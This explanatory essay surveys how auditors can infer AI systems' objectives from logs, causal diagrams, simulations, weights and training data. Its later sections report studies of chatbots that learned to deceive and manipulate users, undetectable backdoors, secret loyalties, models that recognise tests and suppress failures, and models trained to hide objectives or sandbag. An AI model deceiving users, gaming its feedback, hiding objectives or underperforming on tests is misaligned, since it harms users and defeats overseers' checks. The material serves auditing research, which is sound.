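*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same problem in a classic Atari game. The researchers recorded a trained agent's play and masked the opponent's position in the recordings. Because the agent had chosen its shots with the opponent in view, shots to the centre now looked more effective than they were. Two standard learning methods trained on the masked recordings did not produce an effective policy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this bias carries over from one decision to the next and can grow. The survey also gives a correction for logs that include the confounding variable or a suitable proxy.

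When no proxy exists, the analyst can state a limit on how strongly the hidden factors could matter and calculate the range of results it allows. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach using the example of a doctor who chooses treatments partly from the patient's chart and partly from clinical intuition that is not recorded in the data. If the range is wide, the analyst should not rely on the evaluation without collecting more data.

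An auditor of software has an advantage over an auditor of doctors, because the company can in principle record every input its recommender used and the probability it gave each option. If the log contains all the inputs, any remaining variation in the recommender's choices is due to chance. This holds only if the log also includes any staff overrides and any rules the platform applies after the model chooses.

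The recorded action can also be wrong. A log might list what the recommender selected when the viewer's screen showed something else. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) deals with logs that contain only a noisy proxy for the true action, and uses the situation that followed to help infer that action. In simulations, this reduced the bias that comes from treating the proxy as the true action.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

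In off-policy evaluation, the auditor knows the policy and estimates what it would achieve. If the environment changes, the auditor may also need to predict what the agent would choose. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far the agent's observed behaviour narrows the answer. They assume the agent always picks the decision it expects to score best. The basic version of the theory also assumes that the data include the score and every possible decision, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment. Even then, the data do not show what the agent would expect in an environment that works differently.

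Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the original population, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. All of these patients do well on treatment 1, and half of them do well on treatment 0. The AI then moves to patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. For the 40% who would have had it anyway, the records show that treatment 1 leads by 0.2 as a share of all patients. For the other 60%, nobody has seen how either treatment works at the new level. They could all do well only on treatment 0, or all only on treatment 1, so they could change the lead by anything from −0.6 to +0.6. The AI could therefore expect treatment 1 to do better by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4, and the auditor cannot tell which treatment it would choose.

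Bellot and colleagues prove that the auditor can rule out a decision if and only if the worst case for some alternative is better than the best case for that decision. Otherwise, two agents could have produced the same data and yet disagree about which decision is better after the change. Suppose 90% of the original patients already had the new blood pressure, with the same success rates among them. Treatment 1 would then lead by 0.45 among the patients on record, and the remaining 10% could not overturn that lead, so the auditor could be sure the AI would not choose treatment 0.

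Data from several environments narrow the range of possible leads. But if the auditor knows only that something about a variable will change, and not how, the data don't rule out any lead between −1 and +1. An example is "the audience will be different next year."

Looser assumptions about the agent widen the range. If its predictions in the original environment can be off by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the lead in the medical example runs from about −0.55 to +0.88. The agent might also pursue a different measure of health from the recorded one. If nothing links the two measures, behaviour in the original environment gives no information about its choices in the new one. If a patient who is healthy by the recorded measure is also healthy by the agent's measure at least 90% of the time, the lead is between −0.64 and +0.82. To predict choices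 without knowing the goal, an auditor therefore has to assume something about how closely the goal follows the recorded measure, an assumption the behaviour data cannot provide.

The paper has a stronger negative result about fairness. It counts an agent as intending to be fair if the agent expects that the score would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Any behaviour is compatible with an agent that meets this standard, so an auditor with only behaviour data could never show that a system intends to be unfair. The auditor also could not show that the system comes close to meeting the standard.

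### Predictions that do not need the reward

Economists often face a different gap in their data, because they can estimate how the world responds to each action but do not observe the payoffs. Their standard model describes a person or firm that plans ahead and whose choices also depend on random influences the analyst doesn't see. Kang proves that, with suitable settings, this model is equivalent to the earlier model of an agent that earns a small bonus for varied choices. Results about firms therefore also hold for AI systems that fit that model.

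The many payoff functions that fit the same choices sometimes all give the same prediction about a change. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) works out when this happens. One of its examples is a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. The firm pays 9 to enter, pays 5.5 per period to operate and receives 10 for its equipment when it leaves. An analyst who sees only the firm's choices and its profits before these costs cannot recover all three numbers, and would usually set one of them to zero. Setting the equipment value to zero gives an estimated entry cost of −0.5, as if firms were paid to enter, while setting the operating cost to zero gives 113.5. The true values and both sets of estimates fit the firm's behaviour perfectly. The table shows how likely an inactive firm is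 to enter when demand is low.

| Change | True costs | Equipment value set to 0 | Operating cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Entry subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry cost cut by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| High, medium and low demand become equally likely each period | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The analyst can predict the effect of the fixed subsidy without knowing the true costs. From the choices, the analyst can infer how much better one course of action is than another over time, and a subsidy of known size changes that difference by a known amount. The effect of a percentage cut depends on the size of the cost, which the analyst cannot infer from the choices. In the version with a negative entry cost, the cut works as a tax and makes entry less likely.

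The same distinction applies to the rewards *R* and *R′* in the world of states A and B. Agents with *R* and *R′* would still behave identically if someone added a reward of 1 for pressing "stay" in A, but they would behave differently if someone swapped the buttons.

The analyst can also predict what happens when an option disappears, provided the remaining options keep the same rewards and effects. Predictions generally fail when the change affects how the environment responds to the agent's actions. The change in demand in the last row of the table is an exception, because the firm does not influence demand and the analyst knows how demand affects the firm's profits.

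On the video platform, banning recommendations of one category of video would remove an option, so a log might be enough to predict how the recommender would choose among the rest. Switching off autoplay is different, because it changes how viewers respond to every recommendation. A fixed fine for each recommendation of a certain kind resembles the entry subsidy, but only if the auditor can express the fine in the units of the recommender's reward. These predictions also assume that the agent finds the new best policy after the change, which a recommender with frozen weights does not do.

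The difference matters with real data too. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated a model of American farmers' decisions to plant crops in two ways. One version set certain costs of changing land use to zero, and the other used land prices to avoid that assumption. Both predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns, an elasticity of 0.57. But for a change resembling a tax on fertiliser, the first predicted 32% more cropland and the second 16% less.

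Only a narrow set of counterfactuals has a single answer in this way. For the others, *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) calculates the range of answers that fit the data under mild assumptions, such as positive costs. The paper applies the method to an earlier study of export subsidies, which found that subsidising export revenue gave the best return and subsidising entry costs the worst. That ranking held without some of the study's assumptions, but it depended on the assumption that a firm recovers the same amount on leaving the export market whatever the circumstances. Without that assumption, entry subsidies could give the best return.

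## When a system is rewarded for changing its users: causal diagrams and simulations

A claim about a system's incentives, unlike a claim about its goals, can be true before anyone has trained the system. If a company announces a bonus for every contract signed, the bonus rewards overselling even before the company hires any sales staff. Similarly, an auditor who knows how a platform rewards its recommender and how viewers respond can work out which behaviours training would reinforce, without a log or a trained model.

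Training might reinforce behaviour that changes what viewers like. Some tastes are easier to serve, because the platform has more videos to match them or people with those tastes click more predictably. A recommender rewarded for clicks over several weeks could therefore get more clicks by moving people towards the easier tastes.

### Drawing the incentive

A *causal influence diagram* shows which parts of a set-up affect which others. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for its reward, and circles for the other relevant variables. An arrow means one item directly affects another, and an arrow into the square shows what information is available to the system when it makes its decision.

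In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*. Roughly, a system has this incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a means of getting reward. They proved that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to the variable and on to the reward.

Suppose the video platform rewards its recommender for the clicks that viewers actually make over the following weeks. The diagram then contains this path:

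recommendations → viewers' later tastes → later clicks → reward

Now suppose that the company instead fits a model to each viewer's earlier choices, freezes it, and rewards the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. Two chains of arrows leave the recommendations:

recommendations → predicted clicks → reward

recommendations → viewers' later tastes

Recommendations may still change tastes, but no arrow leads from the changed tastes to the reward. The incentive to shift tastes has gone.

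In an invented example of the difference, a recommender picks one clip a day for two days. The viewer clicks on 40% of calm clips and 30% of angry ones, but an angry clip on the first day raises her chance of clicking on an angry clip on the second day to 60%.

| Plan | Expected real clicks | Clicks predicted from earlier tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Calm clip on both days | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
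| Angry clip on both days | 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |

The angry plan is best for real clicks, and the calm plan is best for predicted clicks. The formal definition isolates the part that tastes play. Write *U* for the reward, *X* for tastes, and *X*_*d* for the tastes that some other plan *d* would have produced. There is an incentive on *X* if, for every best policy,

E[*U* with *X* set to *X*_*d*] ≠ E[*U*].

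With real clicks, the angry plan earns 0.9. It would earn only 0.6 if the viewer saw the same angry clips but had the tastes that calm clips would have left her with. With predicted clicks, the calm plan earns 0.8 whatever happens to her tastes.

There is no incentive without the path, whatever the numbers, but the path only makes an incentive possible. Had the angry clips raised her chance of clicking to 45% instead of 60%, the angry plan would have earned 0.75, less than the calm plan, so the system would have had no incentive to change her tastes. Everitt and colleagues also note that the diagrams cannot show which of two incentives is stronger.

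A recommender without this incentive may still change people's tastes as a side effect. The incentive can also return if the company keeps refitting the click model to recent clicks, because changed tastes then affect the new data, which affect the predictions that set the reward. But a frozen model goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics independently of the platform. A recommender that relied on the old model would keep showing them very little political content.

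When a system changes a person's preferences, it raises the question of whether the earlier or later preferences should be used to judge the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) sets out a formal model in which the same outcome can be rated differently under each. It compares eight natural ways to define a good objective in that setting. All eight either risk allowing undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

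### What an auditor can read in documents

Anyone who uses such a diagram has to know the arrows, but many of them follow from the company's own design choices.

| Part of the diagram | Where an auditor could look |
|---|---|
| What the reward counts | Reward code, and the data behind any model that predicts clicks |
| How far ahead training looks | Training settings, and the rules for choosing between versions |
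| What the recommender observes | List of input features |
| Whether recommendations change tastes | Evidence about viewers |
| Whether changed tastes bring more clicks | Evidence about viewers |

The time horizon matters because a system has no training incentive to influence results that its training leaves out. In the example above, a recommender that learned only from same-day clicks would choose the calm clip on the first day. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proved a general version of this. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Their method removes that incentive by optimising one step at a time, and adds an overseer's score for how useful each action looks for the future.

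In one of their experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass, while the one-step method did not. But the researchers warn that even with the incentive removed, the trained model could have acquired the behaviour in some other way. They also found that the problem can return if the overseer's scores depend on actual outcomes. An auditor who saw a one-step horizon in the settings would still need to find out how the company produced the scores.

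A system can also be optimized over a longer horizon than its training settings specify. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* reports a test in which an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. The researchers set the agent to count only the current round, so it should defect, and with simple training it nearly always did. They then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations the agents often cooperated, because this selection favoured copies that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation. A company that keeps whichever version of its recommender holds viewers longest over a month makes a similar selection, even if each version trains on immediate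 clicks. An auditor would need the records of those choices as well as the training code.

The list of inputs also helps show which facts about a person affect the best decision. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their example, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grades. The best predictor therefore responds to race even though race is not an input. If the university removes the school from the inputs, the incentive to respond to race disappears.

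A diagram that contains only the recorded variables can miss the most important path. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The platform's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a circle for users' tastes, which no log records directly, and the path that creates the incentive to change people passes through that circle.

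### Why finding the arrows takes experiments

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) asked how to find such a diagram when nobody knows it. Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time, and choosing left 30%.

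A log of this mouse, like the log of the agent with two buttons, could not show whether the mouse is after the cheese or following a fixed rule. To find out, an experimenter would have to put the cheese mostly on the left, let the mouse learn about the change, and see whether it starts going left. The researchers' algorithm takes the results of such experiments as input and, under suitable assumptions, identifies which variables are decisions and which are the objectives behind them.

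The mouse must have time to adapt. If the experimenter moved the cheese once without the mouse knowing, the mouse would still go right, whatever it wanted. A recommender with frozen weights can't adapt either, so Kenton and colleagues usually count the training process, rather than the frozen policy, as the thing that adapts. To apply their method, an auditor would have to change how viewers respond and then retrain the recommender.

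Kasirzadeh and Evans need a similar comparison to define *user tampering*, which means influencing people's preferences in order to earn more reward later. They call tampering "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward that way. A system "exploits" tampering if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. Documents and evidence about viewers could show that tampering is learnable. No platform has logs from that hypothetical world, so showing that a system exploits tampering requires a simulator or other evidence.

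Logs can help with one of the missing arrows. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) points out that because recommenders choose partly at random, everyday use produces many very small experiments. If platforms logged two more elements of each interaction, analysts could use those experiments to estimate the causal effects of content features. An auditor might then learn whether angry clips make people more likely to click on more of them. The auditor would still not know what the recommender would have learned from viewers who responded differently.

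### Simulations with invented viewers

Researchers can use a simulator to rerun training under any rule for how people respond, which they can't do with logs. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* includes an early example from 2020, in which small recommenders choose news articles. Seeing an article increases a simulated reader's interest in its topic, and readers who like what they see come back more often. Over 20 runs with 20 recommenders each, population-based training made readers' interests drift faster and further than simple training did, but only among recommenders that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy. Among less accurate ones, it reduced drift.

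Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a recommender would learn to polarise people. It recommended 30 articles to each simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each article. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and 10% for the others. Each article from the opposing side raised the user's chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to a ceiling of 75%. If each one raised it by a fifth, four right-wing articles would bring it to the ceiling. Showing those four and then 26 left-wing articles would get about 20 clicks, compared with 12 from showing only left-wing articles.

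The researchers trained the recommender on five types of user with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. With left-wing users, it first inferred their views, then showed them mostly right-wing articles even though these earned few clicks, and spent the second half on left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The recommender could not shift the centrist's tastes in this simulation, and it showed articles that matched them. It used the same strategy on types of user that were not in its training.

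A much simpler rule, which recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most-clicked source, earned similar rewards. The researchers see this as further cause for concern, because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy when a milder one would have done about as well. An auditor therefore could not have detected the tampering from the number of clicks.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict from logs how a recommender would change its users' preferences. Their data were 10,000 simulated histories, each with ten rounds of recommendations and choices. They trained a model to infer a user's current tastes from past choices and predict the next choice, then used it to simulate how those tastes would develop under a new recommender. To work on real logs, the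 method needs histories from varied recommenders because, like other estimates from logs, it is unreliable for recommendations the logs don't cover.

They also needed a standard for unwanted change. They scored each recommender's choices by users' current tastes, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations, which stand in for natural change.

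| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Far-sighted, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by moving users to tastes that made them more predictable. The choices it led them to make had no value when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender caused a weaker shift in the same direction, although it had no incentive to plan a shift.

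These figures come from the simulator's true users. When the researchers estimated the same scores with the model they had learned from logs, the ranking of the recommenders stayed the same, but the harmful ones looked better than they were. For a far-sighted recommender trained on the learned model, the estimated total was 7.17, while the true total was 3.36. An auditor who used this method could have identified the worse recommender but would have underestimated how bad it was. The method also assumes that the analyst knows how users' tastes lead to choices, although moderate errors in that assumption made little difference in the tests.

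*Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to propose a limit on how far a system may move a person's preferences from where a reference policy would have taken them, with one cap on each step and another on the total. To check compliance, an auditor would have to estimate how the reference policy would have changed the same person's preferences, which the deployed system's log does not show.

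Later simulations moved from recommenders to language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, because they could not see the error and rated the reply well. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

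El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the researchers told the models to stay truthful.

### Does a simulated user build in the answer?

The obvious objection to these studies is that the researchers built in the incentive they found. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote into their simulation the rule that opposing articles polarise people, which greatly simplifies the field research they cite. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* states that drift occurs in its news simulation "by construction". Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a far-sighted recommender would act on its incentive, and they say that not every real setting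 is like this.

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) makes a different assumption about users, that they sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to keep their opinions from moving too far. A platform would gain less from trying to change such users. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) argues that recommender simulations differ so much, and have such poorly explained methods, that their results are hard to interpret, generalise or replicate. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) still warns that modelling choices critically shape the outcomes.

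The researchers can reply that they specified how users respond, but not the systems' strategies. They did not program the news recommender to profile people, polarise them and then recommend news that suited their new tastes, or to leave centrists alone. The chatbot started with safety training and had to find the harmful replies by chance, yet it learned them within a few rounds. The results are therefore evidence of which strategies a training method will produce if people respond as assumed.

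Williams and colleagues also argue that their result requires only a small minority of users to reward harmful answers, which people may do because they like validation, think only of the short term or can't see what the chatbot did. This is a good answer to the objection that the simulated users are unrealistic on average. But the researchers also wrote signs of gullibility into the vulnerable users' backgrounds, which the chatbot could recognise. Real people may give fainter signs, and finding out how faint requires studies of real users.

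## What model weights and training data add: experiments with planted objectives

Simulations show which strategies a training method tends to produce, but an auditor usually has to judge one finished system. If the platform hands over its model weights, the regulator can compute the recommender's ranking for any viewer history, including ones not in the log. The regulator can also alter the activations that produce the ranking, or train the model further, and see what changes.

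As with query access, the auditor has to invent the inputs and the viewer's reactions. This matters little for a single ranking, but testing a claim about what the recommender does to a viewer over a month requires thirty days of invented reactions. For a language model agent, the auditor has to write the emails, files and error messages it reads.

### Backdoors that no efficient test finds

Choosing inputs is hard because the one that reveals the objective may be very rare. A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a secret signal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal.

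The construction uses digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message. The developer adds a check to an ordinary classifier that flips the output if one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. The holder of the secret key can turn any input into a trigger by changing it slightly. An auditor without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist and that the auditor has realistic computing power.

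An auditor with the weights might notice the signature check, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for two simple types of model, even the weights and the training data would not help. One type trains only its last layer, on top of a fixed layer of random features (the "random Fourier features" method), and the other is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. The developer draws the supposedly random numbers from a subtly skewed distribution, and detecting the skew would require solving problems that researchers believe are intractable. These proofs don't cover the deep networks behind current language models, and they concern deliberate sabotage rather than anything that ordinary training produces. An audit can still find a hidden objective, but the proofs rule out a general guarantee that it will, so a failed search is weak evidence that a developer hasn't deliberately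 hidden one.

Much simpler methods can hide an objective from an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes language models trained to favour a particular party under certain conditions. Five black-box techniques had a detection rate of 0%, even when the auditors knew which conditions activated the loyalty. The rate rose modestly once they knew whom the models favoured.

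### Models that recognise tests

Another weakness of invented inputs is that a model may detect that they are invented. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points out that if a model can detect when testers are trying to provoke a failure, and suppresses the behaviour they are looking for, an absence of failures is no longer strong evidence that the model is robust.

A model's output does not always reveal its suspicions. To look for unstated ones, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a tool that turns a model's internal activations into text, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the descriptions have to carry information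 about the activation.

They applied the tool to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 sets of test problems. On ten of them, the tool found signs that the model recognised a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never said so in writing. In one test, the model learns that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. The model declined to blackmail him and expressed no suspicion in its written reasoning, but the tool's output included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". An auditor with only the transcript would have counted this as good behaviour under pressure.

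In real use the signs were rarer. The tool flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of coding work inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing tests. For ordinary conversations on the company's chat site, Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* gives a rate below 1%. Nobody can check such readings against what a model "believes", so the researchers checked whether the readings moved in the expected direction. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven test sets to look more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same on every one. They treat the measure as a way to compare tests, since a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

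### Replaying real prompts

An auditor who holds both the weights and a log can avoid inventing prompts. They remove the old model's final reply from a logged conversation and let the new model answer instead. OpenAI researchers described this method in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025). It brought to light a fault in GPT-5.1, which had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. (Investigators of AI incidents in 2026 used a related technique, restarting a model partway through a recorded transcript.)

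Replay can substitute for the deployment setting for only one reply. After that, the log contains the user's response to the old model, and the user might have responded differently to the new one. The same problem affects an agent's tools, because a logged file or web page shows the state of the world after the old agent acted. In the notation used earlier, replay draws the situations *s* from real use but cannot supply the *s′* that would follow a new action. The conversations also come from people who had chosen to use the old model.

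A company can check how well replay predicts behaviour by comparing the replay estimate with what the new model does after release. An outside auditor would need logs from both periods to make the same comparison.

### Recovering the environment from the agent

Querying a system usually cannot reveal P, the environment's response, but sufficiently general agents are an exception. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General Agents Contain World Models* that the policy of such an agent contains an approximate copy of P, which an auditor can extract by giving the agent instructions.

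To estimate the probability *p* that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, the auditor tells the agent to try the action *n* times. The agent may aim either for *s′* to follow at most *k* times or for it to follow more than *k* times, and its first move shows which it has chosen. A competent agent picks the likelier outcome. By raising *k* until the choice switches, the auditor learns roughly how often the agent's policy treats *s′* as following. The error in the estimate of *p* is at most

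√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where δ measures how far the agent falls short. It must achieve every goal of up to *n* stages with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. For *p* = 0.5 and a perfect agent, goals with 51 stages give an error of at most 0.10, and goals with 201 stages at most 0.05. If the agent manages only half the best possible success rate, the first figure rises to 0.14.

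"General" is therefore a demanding condition. The agent has to accept any goal of this form and pursue it competently over many stages, in an environment with a limited number of fully visible states and fixed rules, where every state is reachable from every other. The same paper proves that the policy of an agent that considers only immediate results need not determine P at all. A video recommender does not meet the condition, because it accepts no such goals and cannot observe viewers' tastes. An auditor of a general-purpose software agent has better prospects, but would recover a model of the environment in which the agent is competent, with no assurance that the model would hold if the environment changed. The auditor would also not learn the agent's own reward, having supplied all the goals.

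### The hidden-objective game of 2025

Proofs set limits on what an auditor can learn from a model, and researchers use *auditing games* to test what auditors achieve in practice. In these games, one group secretly trains a defect into a model and another group tries to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku the objective of getting high scores from reward models. A *reward model* is an AI system that scores a chatbot's replies during training, in imitation of human judges.

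The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained the model on fictional documents about these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Because the model's responses readily disclosed what it was doing, they also trained it to conceal its reasons.

The researchers had good evidence that this produced a goal as well as a set of habits. The model also exploited the five remaining biases, along with new ones that it learned about only during testing. The only connection between chocolate in an omelette and the other behaviours is the model's information that reward models score them all highly. When the researchers changed that information, the behaviour changed too, which is close to the criterion for an agent that Kenton and colleagues turned into an experiment. But the researchers knew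 which information to change, and an auditor who had not yet thought of reward models would have had no reason to try this.

Four teams then investigated without knowing how their colleagues had trained the model. After a period of open exploration, each team received one example of the odd behaviour, then had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams had the weights and a representative sample of the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth team, which could only query the model and had no training data, failed.

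The successful teams catalogued strange replies and asked the model to rate its own character (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also wrote the opening of a reply as if it came from a private notepad, and the model's continuation sometimes revealed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which match a recognisable concept. The researcher entered a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours and browsed the features that became active, one of which led to training documents about reward-model biases. With those documents, a team could read the full list of biases or ask the model for it.

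An auditor who can only chat with the model finds many separate quirks. For example, the model puts chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when asked why, gives a vague answer about depth of flavour. Each quirk supports a claim about the model's behaviour, but the fourth team did not have the documents that described the quirks' common cause.

### What the data contributed and what the weights contributed

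The fourth team lacked both weights and training data, so its failure doesn't show which of them mattered more. In its account of the game, Anthropic calls access to the training data crucial, and a follow-up test supports this. The researchers took the sentence that the fastest team had given to the sparse autoencoder and used it in an ordinary text search of the training data. The search found the incriminating documents just as well, without using the model.

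Text search failed to explain why the model put chocolate in an omelette, since searching the training data for omelettes turns up recipes. The researchers used the sparse autoencoder to find features for reward-model bias that were active while the model wrote its recipe. They turned those features up and down and confirmed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. The training documents supported a claim about what the developers taught the model, and analysis of the weights connected that teaching to a particular behaviour.

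Even the evidence from the weights depended partly on the data. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI agents audited the same model in an earlier experiment by Bricken and colleagues. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the fictional documents about reward-model bias.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported a way around this. They gave agents built on another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the case and the tool that describes activations in words. The agents could not see the documents, and the tool had not been trained on them, but some agents still found the cause. In a typical success, the agent got the audited model to write a recipe with chocolate, applied the tool, and read in its output that the behaviour was an instance of known reward-model bias. Sparse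 autoencoders trained without the documents did not reliably help.

The tool started from a copy of the audited model, so it inherited what that model had learned. Its output also depended on which layer of the network it was trained on. Versions trained on a later layer described specific biases but did not mention reward models. The tool helped agents explain quirks, but it did not help them find many more.

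Surprisingly, agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the fictional documents, did better than agents that could search all the training data. Those with all the data assumed that the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly looked there. An auditor who receives a company's complete training records could easily make the same mistake, with far more data to search.

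Weights and data together can also expose faults that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model strongly represented the user as a non-native English speaker well before it wrote any foreign words. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language.

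### Tests on many models

One model and four teams are too few to compare methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from an open model with 70 billion parameters. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess.

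An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Altering activations to make the model more "honest" | 22.3% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
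| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results. Without it, the last three methods were no better than chat, largely because the agent seldom used them well. Sheshadri and colleagues count these methods as black-box, but an auditor would need more than a chat window to use them.

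Tools that inspect the model's internals did worse than the best of these methods. They raised average success from 40% to 47% on models trained with documents and the weaker method of preventing confessions, but lowered it by about four percentage points with the stronger method. The agents sometimes missed evidence that the tools found. In a model that cheated by writing the expected test answers into its code, one tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles.

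*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a higher score, 59%, for a small add-on that trains a model to report what it has learned. In that comparison, the next-best method reached 53% and the best white-box method 44%. The 59% is only one percentage point above what Sheshadri and colleagues measured for raw text with a helper.

How the developers had trained a model affected the result more than most tools did. Averaged across tools, agents identified the behaviour in 51% of runs on the easiest models, which, much like the model in the 2025 game, had learned it from documents describing it. They identified it in 22% of runs on the hardest models, which had learned it from examples and received the stronger training against confession. On the hardest models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

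Most of these results concern behaviour claims. To identify flattery, an agent had to show that the model flatters people, but not what purpose the flattery serves. Results were less encouraging in a test where auditors also had to recognise harmless models as harmless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined *sandbagging*, in which a model hides abilities during a test. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and their partners trained two models to underperform unless a password was present. They also trained three harmless decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

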